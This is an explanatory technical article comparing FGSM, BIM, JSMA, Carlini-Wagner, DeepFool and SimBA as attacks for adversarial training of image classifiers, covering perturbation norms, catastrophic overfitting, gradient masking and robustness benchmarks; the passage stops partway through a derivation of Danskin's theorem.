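# FGSM, BIM, JSMA, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and SimBA compared as attacks for adversarial training

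## What it means to train a network against an attack

In adversarial training, a developer tries to make a neural network harder to fool by attacking it during training and teaching it the correct labels for the altered inputs. Six well-known attacks the developer could use are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the basic iterative method (BIM), the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and the Simple Black-box Attack (SimBA). They differ in the information they need about the network, the kind of change they make to an input and the amount of computation they take.

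An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered so that a network misclassifies it. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that a classifier recognised as a panda and shifted its pixel values by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. The classifier then labelled it a gibbon. The difference between the altered input and the original is the perturbation, usually written δ.

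A *training attack* is the attack a defender uses to make examples for adversarial training. The defender alters the inputs but keeps their correct labels, to prepare the network for an adversary who will attack it after training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which introduced JSMA, assume an attacker who alters inputs to a finished network and does not interfere with its training. A training attack should not be confused with data poisoning, in which an adversary tampers with the training data to damage the network that learns from it. Adversarial training can also serve as a remedy against poisoned data, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026).

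### How large is a small change?

"Slightly" needs a measure, and researchers mostly use three. For an image, a feature is one colour value of one pixel.

- The L0 norm counts how many features change.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation: the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single feature.

For an input with three features, the perturbation δ = (0.1, 0, −0.2) has an L0 norm of 2, an L2 norm of about 0.22 and an L-infinity norm of 0.2. An attacker with a tight L0 limit can change only a few pixels, but by as much as necessary, while one with a tight L-infinity limit can change every pixel, but only slightly.

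The largest perturbation that an attack may use is its budget, written ε (epsilon), which can only be interpreted together with the norm used to measure it. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, the usual L-infinity budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving all 3,072 features of such an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget of 0.5 for the same images. A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into uniform grey, which no classifier could label correctly.

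### What the attacker knows, and what the attack solves

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network itself and can compute its gradients, the derivatives that show how its outputs respond to small changes in the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only the network's outputs, or nothing at all. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) divides black-box attackers into those who can read the probability of every class, those who see only the winning label, and those who cannot query the network. The last group must make their examples on a substitute network and hope that they transfer, meaning that they also fool the real one. An attack can also be untargeted, where any wrong label counts as success, or targeted, where the network must produce a particular wrong label.

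More important for training is the problem that an attack sets out to solve. Let L be the loss, the quantity that ordinary training lowers, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. Let θ stand for the network's weights. A fixed-budget attack raises the loss as far as it can without exceeding the budget:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

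A minimal-perturbation attack looks for the smallest change that alters the label:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{such that the network's label for } x+\delta \text{ is not } y$$

Here p denotes the norm. Computing an exact solution to either problem is infeasible for a real network, so every practical attack approximates one. A fixed-budget attack always keeps the perturbation within the budget but may not cause a misclassification, while a successful minimal-perturbation attack causes a misclassification but may exceed any budget the defender cares about.

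FGSM and BIM belong to the first family, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to the second. JSMA and SimBA fit less neatly. Papernot and colleagues state JSMA's goal as a minimal perturbation, while Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, state SimBA's as a constrained one. In practice both are greedy searches that alter the input piece by piece, keep the changes that help, and stop when the label has changed or the allowance has run out. Dong and colleagues, and Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) in *Adversarial Examples*, classify most of the six attacks along these lines.

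| Attack | Family | Norm | Information needed | Targeted? | What it optimises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed-budget, one step | L-infinity; L2 version exists | White-box: gradient of the loss | Untargeted; targeted version exists | Raises the loss, treating it as linear |
| BIM | Fixed-budget, many steps | L-infinity; L2 version exists | White-box: gradient of the loss at each step | Untargeted; targeted version exists | Raises the loss, recomputing the direction at each step |
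| JSMA | Greedy choice of features | L0 | White-box: derivative of each class output with respect to each feature | Targeted | Moves the output towards the target class through few features |
| Carlini-Wagner | Minimal-perturbation | L2; L0 and L-infinity versions exist | White-box: gradients of the class scores | Both | Size of the perturbation plus a penalty for not yet reaching the wrong label |
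| DeepFool | Minimal-perturbation | L2; L-infinity version exists | White-box: gradients of the class scores | Untargeted | Distance to the nearest class boundary, treated as flat |
| SimBA | Greedy random search | L2; L0 when it changes single pixels | Black-box: class probabilities | Both | Lowers the probability of the correct class, or raises that of a target |

A classifier small enough to attack by hand makes these differences concrete. Suppose that an input has three features, each between 0 and 1, and that the classifier computes

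f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4

and assigns one label when f is at least 0 and the other label when f falls below 0. At x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) the value is 1.5 − 1.0 + 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the label is correct. Any attack therefore has to lower f by slightly more than 0.6. The gradient of f is (3, −2, 1) at every point, so the first feature has the most influence and the third the least. No feature can move by more than 0.5 in either direction before it reaches the edge of its range.

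The usual way to turn f into a probability for the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−f)), which gives about 0.65 here, for a loss of about 0.44. Lowering f always raises the loss, so the same change to the input serves both goals on this classifier. On a real network the gradient changes from point to point, so a calculation that is exact for f is only a local approximation.

### The inner search and the outer update

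Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the formula that most later work uses:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

D is the data distribution, E is the average over it, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, for example all those with an L-infinity norm of at most 8/255. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which finds the allowed perturbation of each input that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part is training, which chooses weights that make the average of these worst losses small.

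In practice the two alternate. The developer takes a small batch of training inputs, runs the training attack on them with the weights fixed, and computes the loss on the altered inputs with their correct labels. The developer then keeps the altered inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower that loss. On the small classifier above, the inner search would change x while the coefficients 3, −2, 1 and −0.4 stayed fixed, and the outer update would then change the coefficients for that altered x. A stronger inner search generally gives a more useful update.

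If the worst loss within S is small enough, no allowed perturbation fools the network, whatever attack is used to find it. This guarantee depends on solving the inner problem, and a training attack only approximates the solution. FGSM does so with one step and BIM with many. DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner fit less well because they don't seek the highest loss within S. They normally stop close to the boundary between two labels, where the small classifier's loss is about 0.69, even if the budget would allow a much higher loss. Training on their output therefore does not minimise the worst-case loss for a fixed S, though it may still make the network more robust.

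*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a weakness in the formula itself. A defender cares about whether the label is wrong, and the loss is only a stand-in for that. With three or more classes, a perturbation that leaves the label right can have a higher loss than one that makes it wrong. Suppose that one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and its two rivals 0.30 each. The label is still right, and the loss is 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one rival 0.50, which makes the label wrong but lowers the loss to 0.80. An attack that maximises the loss selects the first perturbation and misses the adversarial example. The same work concludes that training on such perturbations does not guarantee better robustness, although networks trained this way have in fact become much more robust. The min-max problem was still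 the standard definition in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

Developers also vary how much of the training uses altered inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues weighted the losses on original and altered inputs equally, while Mądry and colleagues trained on altered inputs alone. Two popular later methods, TRADES and MART, use both original and altered inputs to keep more accuracy on ordinary data.

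### Fresh examples and stored ones

The inner search depends on the weights θ, so the most harmful perturbation changes whenever the weights do. A faithful implementation therefore attacks the network again at every training step. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in 2014, and described their procedure as continually updating the supply of adversarial examples.

Another procedure, also called adversarial training, takes less computation. The developer runs the attack once, usually on a finished network, adds the results to the training data and trains on the enlarged set. Many published comparisons of training attacks use this procedure, which is especially attractive for slow attacks. But the altered inputs stay fixed, so once the network has learned them, nothing in the training pushes it to resist the new adversarial examples that arise as its weights change.

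An early experiment suggests that how often adversarial examples are generated during training can matter. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Nicolas Papernot and colleagues tested adversarial training on a digit classifier hosted by Google. The service did not let them generate examples at each step, so they added a large number at infrequent intervals. The resulting model misclassified 8.75% of ordinary test digits and 100% of adversarial ones. They then trained a network on their own machines, generating new FGSM examples after every batch with a perturbation budget of 0.3. Adversarial examples of the same size, made on a substitute network, fooled it only 1.31% of the time. The two models differed in more than timing, and the team did not know what kind of model Google had built, so the comparison does not measure the effect of timing alone.

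Some methods mix the two procedures. In cascade adversarial training, the developer makes examples with a multi-step attack on a first network, adds them to the training set of a second network, and generates fresh single-step examples as the second network learns. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists 15% accuracy for this defence on CIFAR-10 under attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.015. The network of Mądry and colleagues, trained entirely on fresh multi-step examples, kept 47% accuracy at about twice that budget. Again, the two defences differ both in the training attack and in when the examples are made. A comparison that reports "adversarial training with DeepFool", for example, is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure was used.

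### Measuring the result

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Attacks that search for minimal perturbations can exceed the budget, so Dong and colleagues count them as successful only when the perturbation fits inside it. Papers often report the attack's success rate instead of robust accuracy, which leaves out the inputs that the network misclassified before the attack. If a network has 90% ordinary accuracy and an attack makes it misclassify half of the inputs it had classified correctly, its robust accuracy is 45% and the attack's success rate is 50%.

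The other common measure is the average smallest perturbation, which is how far, on average, an attack has to move an input before the label changes. It requires no choice of budget, but it can hide how much the required perturbation varies between inputs. If every input to one network needs a perturbation of size 1.0, while half the inputs to another need 0.1 and the other half 1.9, the averages are equal. Yet at a budget of 0.5, the first network has a robust accuracy of 100% and the second has 50%. The measure also depends on the attack, since a less effective one finds larger perturbations than necessary and makes the network look more robust. Dong and colleagues prefer to plot accuracy against a range of budgets, and found that the ranking of two defences can change with the budget or the number of attack steps.

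A high score on any measure can mean either that few adversarial examples exist within the budget or that the attack failed to find them. A score against the training attack alone is especially weak evidence of robustness, because training has fitted the network to that attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on seven-step PGD (projected gradient descent, which is BIM started from a random point inside the budget). The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 50.0% of images altered by the training attack. When the attack used 20 steps, accuracy fell to 45.8%. The same network scored 56.1% against FGSM, so reporting only that figure would noticeably overstate its robustness.

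The gap can be far wider under gradient masking, in which a network's gradients stop pointing to adversarial examples although such examples still exist. A network computes a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. One cause of masking is training that makes the logits very large. The probability of the predicted class then becomes almost exactly 1 and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero, so an attack that follows the gradient has no direction to move in. Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing any decision, which shows that the network was never robust.

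Adversarial training can itself produce masking. In the 2016 digit experiments, the team also trained a network with FGSM at a budget of 0.15 and attacked it at 0.3. Examples computed directly on the network fooled it 10.12% of the time. Examples computed on a substitute, by an attacker with less information, fooled it 38.54% of the time. That order is the wrong way round, and Athalye and colleagues include it in a list of warning signs:

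- single-step attacks do better than multi-step ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- an attack with an unlimited budget does not reach 100% success;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none;
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper concluded that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues did not rely on masked gradients.

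Failures like these created demand for a standard test, and AutoAttack became that test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built it from four attacks that need no tuning for each new network. Two are versions of PGD that set their step size automatically. One raises the ordinary loss, and the other raises a ratio of logit differences that stays the same when all logits are scaled together, so the scaling problem does not affect it. The third, FAB, searches for minimal perturbations. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

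Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. The variety of the four attacks mattered a great deal. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against PGD on the ordinary loss and 0.00% against the ensemble. Other models resisted FAB or Square Attack, but their accuracy collapsed under PGD. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues held up comparatively well, with 44.04% robust accuracy.

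AutoAttack is a minimum standard, since a network may withstand it and still fall to another attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses it to rank models on a public leaderboard, and also invites adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defence. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that at a budget of 8/255 AutoAttack alters images so heavily that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This matters for a live system with a detector in front of it, but less for comparing training attacks, which concerns how the network handles the altered images that reach it. Detectors are also not dependable, since Yuan and colleagues report that the Carlini-Wagner attack gets past most of them.

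By this measure, adversarial training has improved greatly since 2017, but it still lowers accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.6% on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered images. Bunzel could match 96 robust models in that category to ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture, and the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images. A fair comparison of training attacks therefore needs accuracy both under attack and on unaltered images, since a network can gain robustness by giving up accuracy that its users need.

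## Training with FGSM, a single gradient-sign step

FGSM solves the inner search of adversarial training approximately, with one step as large as the budget allows. Its formula comes from treating the loss as linear near the input. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can take any value between −ε and ε, regardless of what happens to the other features. The sum is therefore largest when every feature moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss:

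$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

The approximate loss then rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the slopes gᵢ.

On the small classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4, the loss rises when f falls, so FGSM lowers x₁ and x₃ and raises x₂. A budget of 0.1 turns (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) into (0.4, 0.6, 0.4) and lowers f by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 0.6. That takes f from 0.6 to 0, where the predicted label is still correct. A budget of 0.12 lowers f by 0.72, to −0.12, which changes the predicted label. Because f is linear, no perturbation within the same budget could lower it further.

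The same arithmetic shows why tiny changes can fool a classifier with many inputs. The slopes of f average 2 in size. An attack on a linear classifier with 3,072 features and the same average slope size would need a budget of only about 0.0001 to lower its output by 0.6. Goodfellow and colleagues argued from this that adversarial examples exist because networks behave too linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against that explanation. It found that an image and its FGSM version usually lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. FGSM often works anyway, even though its formula assumes that the network is approximately linear in the FGSM direction.

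FGSM is attractive for training because it needs less computation than multi-step attacks. Computing g takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so FGSM training takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Training with a seven-step attack takes about eight times as much.

### From handwritten digits to ImageNet

Goodfellow and colleagues ran the first FGSM training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The network's error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Its error rate on unaltered digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network averaged 0.78%. Networks trained on random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, so the direction of the perturbation mattered. However, these robustness figures all come from FGSM examples, the attack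 used in training.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied FGSM training to ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced half of each training batch with adversarial examples. They chose the perturbation size at random for each image, because networks trained with a single size had become robust only to that size.

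The network that Kurakin and colleagues trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered test images, but 86.2% of FGSM images at a budget of 2/255 and 88.7% at 8/255. They named this rise in accuracy under attack "label leaking". They say a label has leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding image made without it.

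The leak occurs because FGSM uses the correct label y to compute the gradient. On the small classifier, FGSM changes the features by (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1) if the correct label is the one for f ≥ 0, and by the opposite amounts if it is the other. A model that could detect these signs could identify the label without using the rest of the input. A deep network's gradient varies from image to image, which makes the pattern harder to detect, but Kurakin and colleagues believe the transformation is still simple enough for a network to learn.

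Their remedy was to avoid using the true label, in both training and testing, by stepping towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Accuracy on altered images then stayed between 72.0% and 73.4%, below the 77.3% on unaltered ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) nevertheless reports label leaking in networks whose training examples were made without the true labels. It attributes the leaking to single-step training reshaping the loss until a small step along the gradient sign lowers it, which would make label leaking a symptom of gradient masking.

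In the ImageNet experiments, a network trained on single steps towards the least likely class kept 74.5% accuracy against that attack at a budget of 8/255. When the attack took many small steps towards the same class, accuracy fell to 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports severe label leaking and gradient masking with single-step training on ImageNet at 16/255, and similar problems on smaller images at 12/255 and 16/255. On ImageNet, it used two steps to remedy this.

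More recently, Khamaiseh, Jost and colleagues (2025) tested an FGSM-trained WideResNet-34, a large image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Their paper, *Powerful & Generalizable, Why not both?*, then introduces a training method that combines several attacks.

| Test | Accuracy of the FGSM-trained network |
|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 85.59% |
| FGSM | 81.55% |
| PGD with 20 steps | 0.04% |
| BIM with momentum | 0.0% |
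| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

Accuracy is only four percentage points lower against FGSM than on unaltered images, so the overall figures show no evidence of label leaking. Despite this small drop, FGSM training gives no robustness to the stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues also found that their FGSM-trained networks failed against PGD.

### How the collapse happens

*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting. Robustness to multi-step attacks grows normally at first, then vanishes, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data), while accuracy against the training attack stays high. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reported such a collapse in a ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy against PGD dropped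 from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The process runs roughly like this:

1. Early in training, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so FGSM finds something close to the worst perturbation. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, the average loss under PGD was never more than 5% above the average loss under FGSM before the collapse.
2. Training lowers the loss at the points FGSM reaches, which all lie a full ε away from the image in every feature. Nothing directly lowers it at the points in between, and the loss surface begins to bend.
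3. The bend eventually becomes so sharp that a full step jumps over a region of misclassified points and lands where the network is right again. The gradient at the original image no longer leads to a harmful perturbation.
4. FGSM now produces easy examples, and training on them is much like training on unaltered images. Ordinary accuracy improves, the training loss looks healthy, and robustness does not return.

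Suppose an image is misclassified after a step of 4/255 but classified correctly after a step of 8/255 in the same direction. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 checks only the farther point, so it misses the error. PGD, moving 2/255 at a time, passes through the vulnerable region.

*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a collapsed network attacked with FGSM steps of different sizes. The network's accuracy was high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, and it fits the observation on ImageNet ten years earlier that training at a fixed budget gave robustness only at that budget. It also explains how accuracy on FGSM images can exceed accuracy on unaltered ones, because the region in which the network gives the correct label may be wider around the FGSM image than around the original.

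Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how much the loss bends around an image using gradient alignment, the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within the budget. It equals 1 if the loss is linear there and is close to 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. They produced the same failure in a tiny network with a single layer of four filters, where one filter had become an edge detector that amplified small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not find particular filters responsible for the failure.

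Further training does not repair the damage because the training loss has almost no slope leading back to the robust weights. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) saved a network's weights every 100 batches through a collapse. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, which remained robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by no more than 7.5% but removed 69% to 77% of the robustness.

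Other researchers describe the collapse in terms of what the network has learned. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, a planted pattern that makes a network give a particular answer. This resembles Kurakin and colleagues' account of label leaking, with the FGSM perturbation as the pattern. These accounts are compatible with the bent loss surface, since they concern the features that cause the bend.

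### Random starts, aligned gradients and more noise

The simplest fix is to stop training when accuracy against PGD collapses. Wong and colleagues detected the collapse by checking that accuracy on a small batch during training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, stopping early raised the final accuracy against PGD from 0.00% to 38.86%. But the network had not finished learning, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.14% instead of 85.18%.

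Their main proposal was a random start. For each image, the method

1. draws a random change η between −ε and ε for every feature;
2. computes the gradient at x + η and moves every feature by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign;
3. cuts back any total change larger than ε.

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, a feature's perturbation that starts at −5/255 and moves up ends at +5/255. One that starts at +5/255 and moves up would reach +15/255, so the method clips it to +8/255. The final perturbations therefore vary in size, whereas plain FGSM always changes a feature by exactly ε.

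With α equal to ε, the random start raised accuracy against PGD from 0.00% to 44.01%. A step of 10/255 gave 46.06%, but a step of 16/255 caused the collapse again. Each run took about 12 minutes on one graphics card. Seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, so the paper's claim that FGSM training is as effective as PGD training was too strong even by its own figures. The two were much closer on MNIST, where Wong and colleagues computed the exact share of test digits on which no perturbation within a budget of 0.1 could fool a small network. That share was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training. Because this result does not depend on the strength of any attack, it shows that single-step training can produce genuine robustness.

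Wong and colleagues thought that the random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every feature by exactly ε, as FGSM does. Training on these less varied examples gave 50.64% robust accuracy, against 50.48% for normal PGD training. They proposed instead that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter on average, and the linear approximation is better over a short distance. At a budget of 8/255, the random-start perturbation has about the same average L2 length as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. Plain FGSM with that smaller step and no randomness reached 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. (Both runs used early stopping.)

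If a random start helps by shortening the steps, it should only delay the failure to larger perturbation budgets, as it did on CIFAR-10. Plain FGSM training worked there up to a budget of 6/255, and the random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. On ImageNet, however, random-start training at 6/255 collapsed after three epochs, while plain FGSM training did not. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat the ImageNet experiment with different random seeds because it required too much computation.

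Their own repair, GradAlign, acts on the bending directly. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\bigl[\,1-\cos\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\ \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Here η is a random point within the budget and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way and grows as they diverge. GradAlign prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10 even at a budget of 32/255, and in runs of up to 200 epochs. But training has to differentiate a gradient, which made it about three times slower than FGSM training and lost much of FGSM's speed advantage over PGD.

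N-FGSM, from *Make Some Noise* (2022), takes far less compute. It adds noise to the image before the FGSM step and treats this noise as ordinary data augmentation. The noise may exceed the budget ε, and N-FGSM does not clip the result back to ε, so the final training example can lie outside the budget that the defender will later test.

### The strongest single-step methods of 2025 and 2026

*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty fast training methods using the same network, training schedule and data. The figures below are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

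| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 69.17% | 37.28% | 33 minutes |
| FGSM with random start | 77.66% | 43.09% | 32 minutes |
| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 32 minutes |
| GradAlign | 79.39% | 47.99% | 94 minutes |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 44 minutes |
| LIET | 80.68% | 49.99% | 43 minutes |
| NuAT | 80.98% | 50.10% | 49 minutes |
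| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 117 minutes |

Plain FGSM scores 37.28% here rather than zero because Pan and Yao keep the version of each network that does best against PGD on held-out images, which amounts to early stopping. They also average the weights during training. PGD training without this averaging reached only 44.33%, so some of the progress in the table probably comes from averaging rather than better attacks.

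The three best single-step methods change different parts of the procedure. FGSM-PGI, from *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), starts from perturbations found earlier in training. LIET, published in 2025, removes information about the label during training, similar to the 2016 remedy for label leaking. NuAT penalises differences between a network's outputs on original and altered images. All three come within about 0.6 percentage points of PGD in less than half the time, but their accuracy on unaltered images is 1.4 to 2.6 points lower.

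The methods differ more on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, LIET reached 19.88% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.77% for PGD with weight averaging and 10.20% for NuAT.

Pan has since made slightly more progress with a method based on the finding about weight drift. It penalises differences between the network's outputs on original and altered images, and after every epoch it measures accuracy against ten-step PGD on held-out images. If this accuracy falls more than eight percentage points below its best value, the method replaces the current weights with their running average. The method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in 63 minutes. On CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes, it reached 27.15%, just above the 26.90% from PGD training.

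On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none did with them. But four runs are very few, and Pan calculates that the result is still compatible with a collapse rate as high as 53%. In one collapsed run, accuracy against PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, and the resets cannot catch such a failure. Pan also co-authored the benchmark and LIET, so a replication by another group would be valuable.

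Teymourian and colleagues approached the problem through the size of the step. Their method, SORA, compares the gradient at the start of the FGSM step with the gradient at the end. Ordinary training computes almost all of the second gradient anyway, so the comparison is nearly free. Let g be the first gradient and g′ the second. The method keeps a running average v of the ratio

$$\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)\cdot g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

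where the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of g. On a linear loss the two gradients are equal and the ratio is 1. As the loss bends, the ratio falls, and SORA shortens the next step to 0.02/(1 − v), up to a maximum of twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, the step stays at its maximum of 16/255 as long as v is above about 0.68. If v falls to 0, the step shrinks to about 5/255. Each feature then moves by a random fraction of that step.

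On CIFAR-10 the step stayed at its maximum almost throughout, so the method had little to correct. The difference appeared on PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, where N-FGSM kept 1.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and SORA kept 35.54%. The gap was smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where N-FGSM kept 15.52% and SORA kept 18.56%. Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed across datasets. They also searched for better settings for the older methods on PathMNIST, but found none that worked there without much worse results on other datasets such as CIFAR-10.

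The SORA paper credits the method's success partly to more varied perturbations, but its ablation points mainly to step size. Removing the random fractions barely changed accuracy on PathMNIST against ten-step PGD, from 45.56% to 45.35%, while removing the adaptive step reduced it to 17.23%. This agrees with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's explanation of the random start, in which a single step works only as far as the loss stays close to linear.

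## Training with BIM, many small steps within a fixed budget

BIM replaces FGSM's single large step with many small ones and recomputes the gradient after each, so it can follow a loss that bends. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced it in 2016. The attack starts at the original input, x⁰ = x, and repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\bigl(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\bigr)$$

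where α is the step size. After each step, Clip pulls back any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value. It also keeps every feature within its legal range, such as 0 to 1 for a pixel. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a feature that moved up five times in a row would reach +10/255, so Clip returns it to +8/255.

On a linear model, BIM's extra steps give no advantage over a single FGSM step of the same total size. The gradient of the classifier f(x) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − 0.4 is (3, −2, 1) everywhere, so every step moves the features in the same directions. Three BIM steps of 0.04 take (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) to (0.38, 0.62, 0.38) and lower f to −0.12. A single FGSM step of 0.12 ends at the same point. BIM can beat FGSM only if the loss is curved within the budget.

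Suppose an input has one feature, and changing it by d raises the loss by 4d − 20d². The slope of this gain is 4 − 40d, and the budget is 0.2. At d = 0 the slope is 4, so FGSM's linear approximation predicts a gain of 0.8 at the edge of the budget. FGSM moves there, but the real gain at d = 0.2 is 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the altered input is no harder for the network than the original. BIM with steps of 0.05 first reaches d = 0.05, where the gain is 0.15 and the slope is still positive. Its next step reaches d = 0.1, where the gain is 0.2, the highest within the budget. The slope there is zero, so BIM stays. With steps of 0.04, it would overshoot the peak and alternate between d = 0.08 and d = 0.12, where the gain is 0.192.

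Projected gradient descent (PGD) applies the same update as BIM, but from a random starting point. "Projected" refers to the clipping, which moves a point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. The random start helps when the gradient at the original input is uninformative. If changing the feature by d raised the loss by 5d², the slope at d = 0 would be zero and BIM would never move. PGD starting at d = 0.03 would climb to d = 0.2, where the loss is 0.2 higher than at the original input.

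### Why training can treat the perturbation as fixed

Holding the altered input fixed during the weight update seems to ignore something, because the worst perturbation depends on the weights and shifts as they change. Mądry and colleagues justified the shortcut with Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimisation. Let φ be the worst loss on one input:

$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

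If the loss is smooth and a single perturbation δ* attains this maximum, the theorem gives

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

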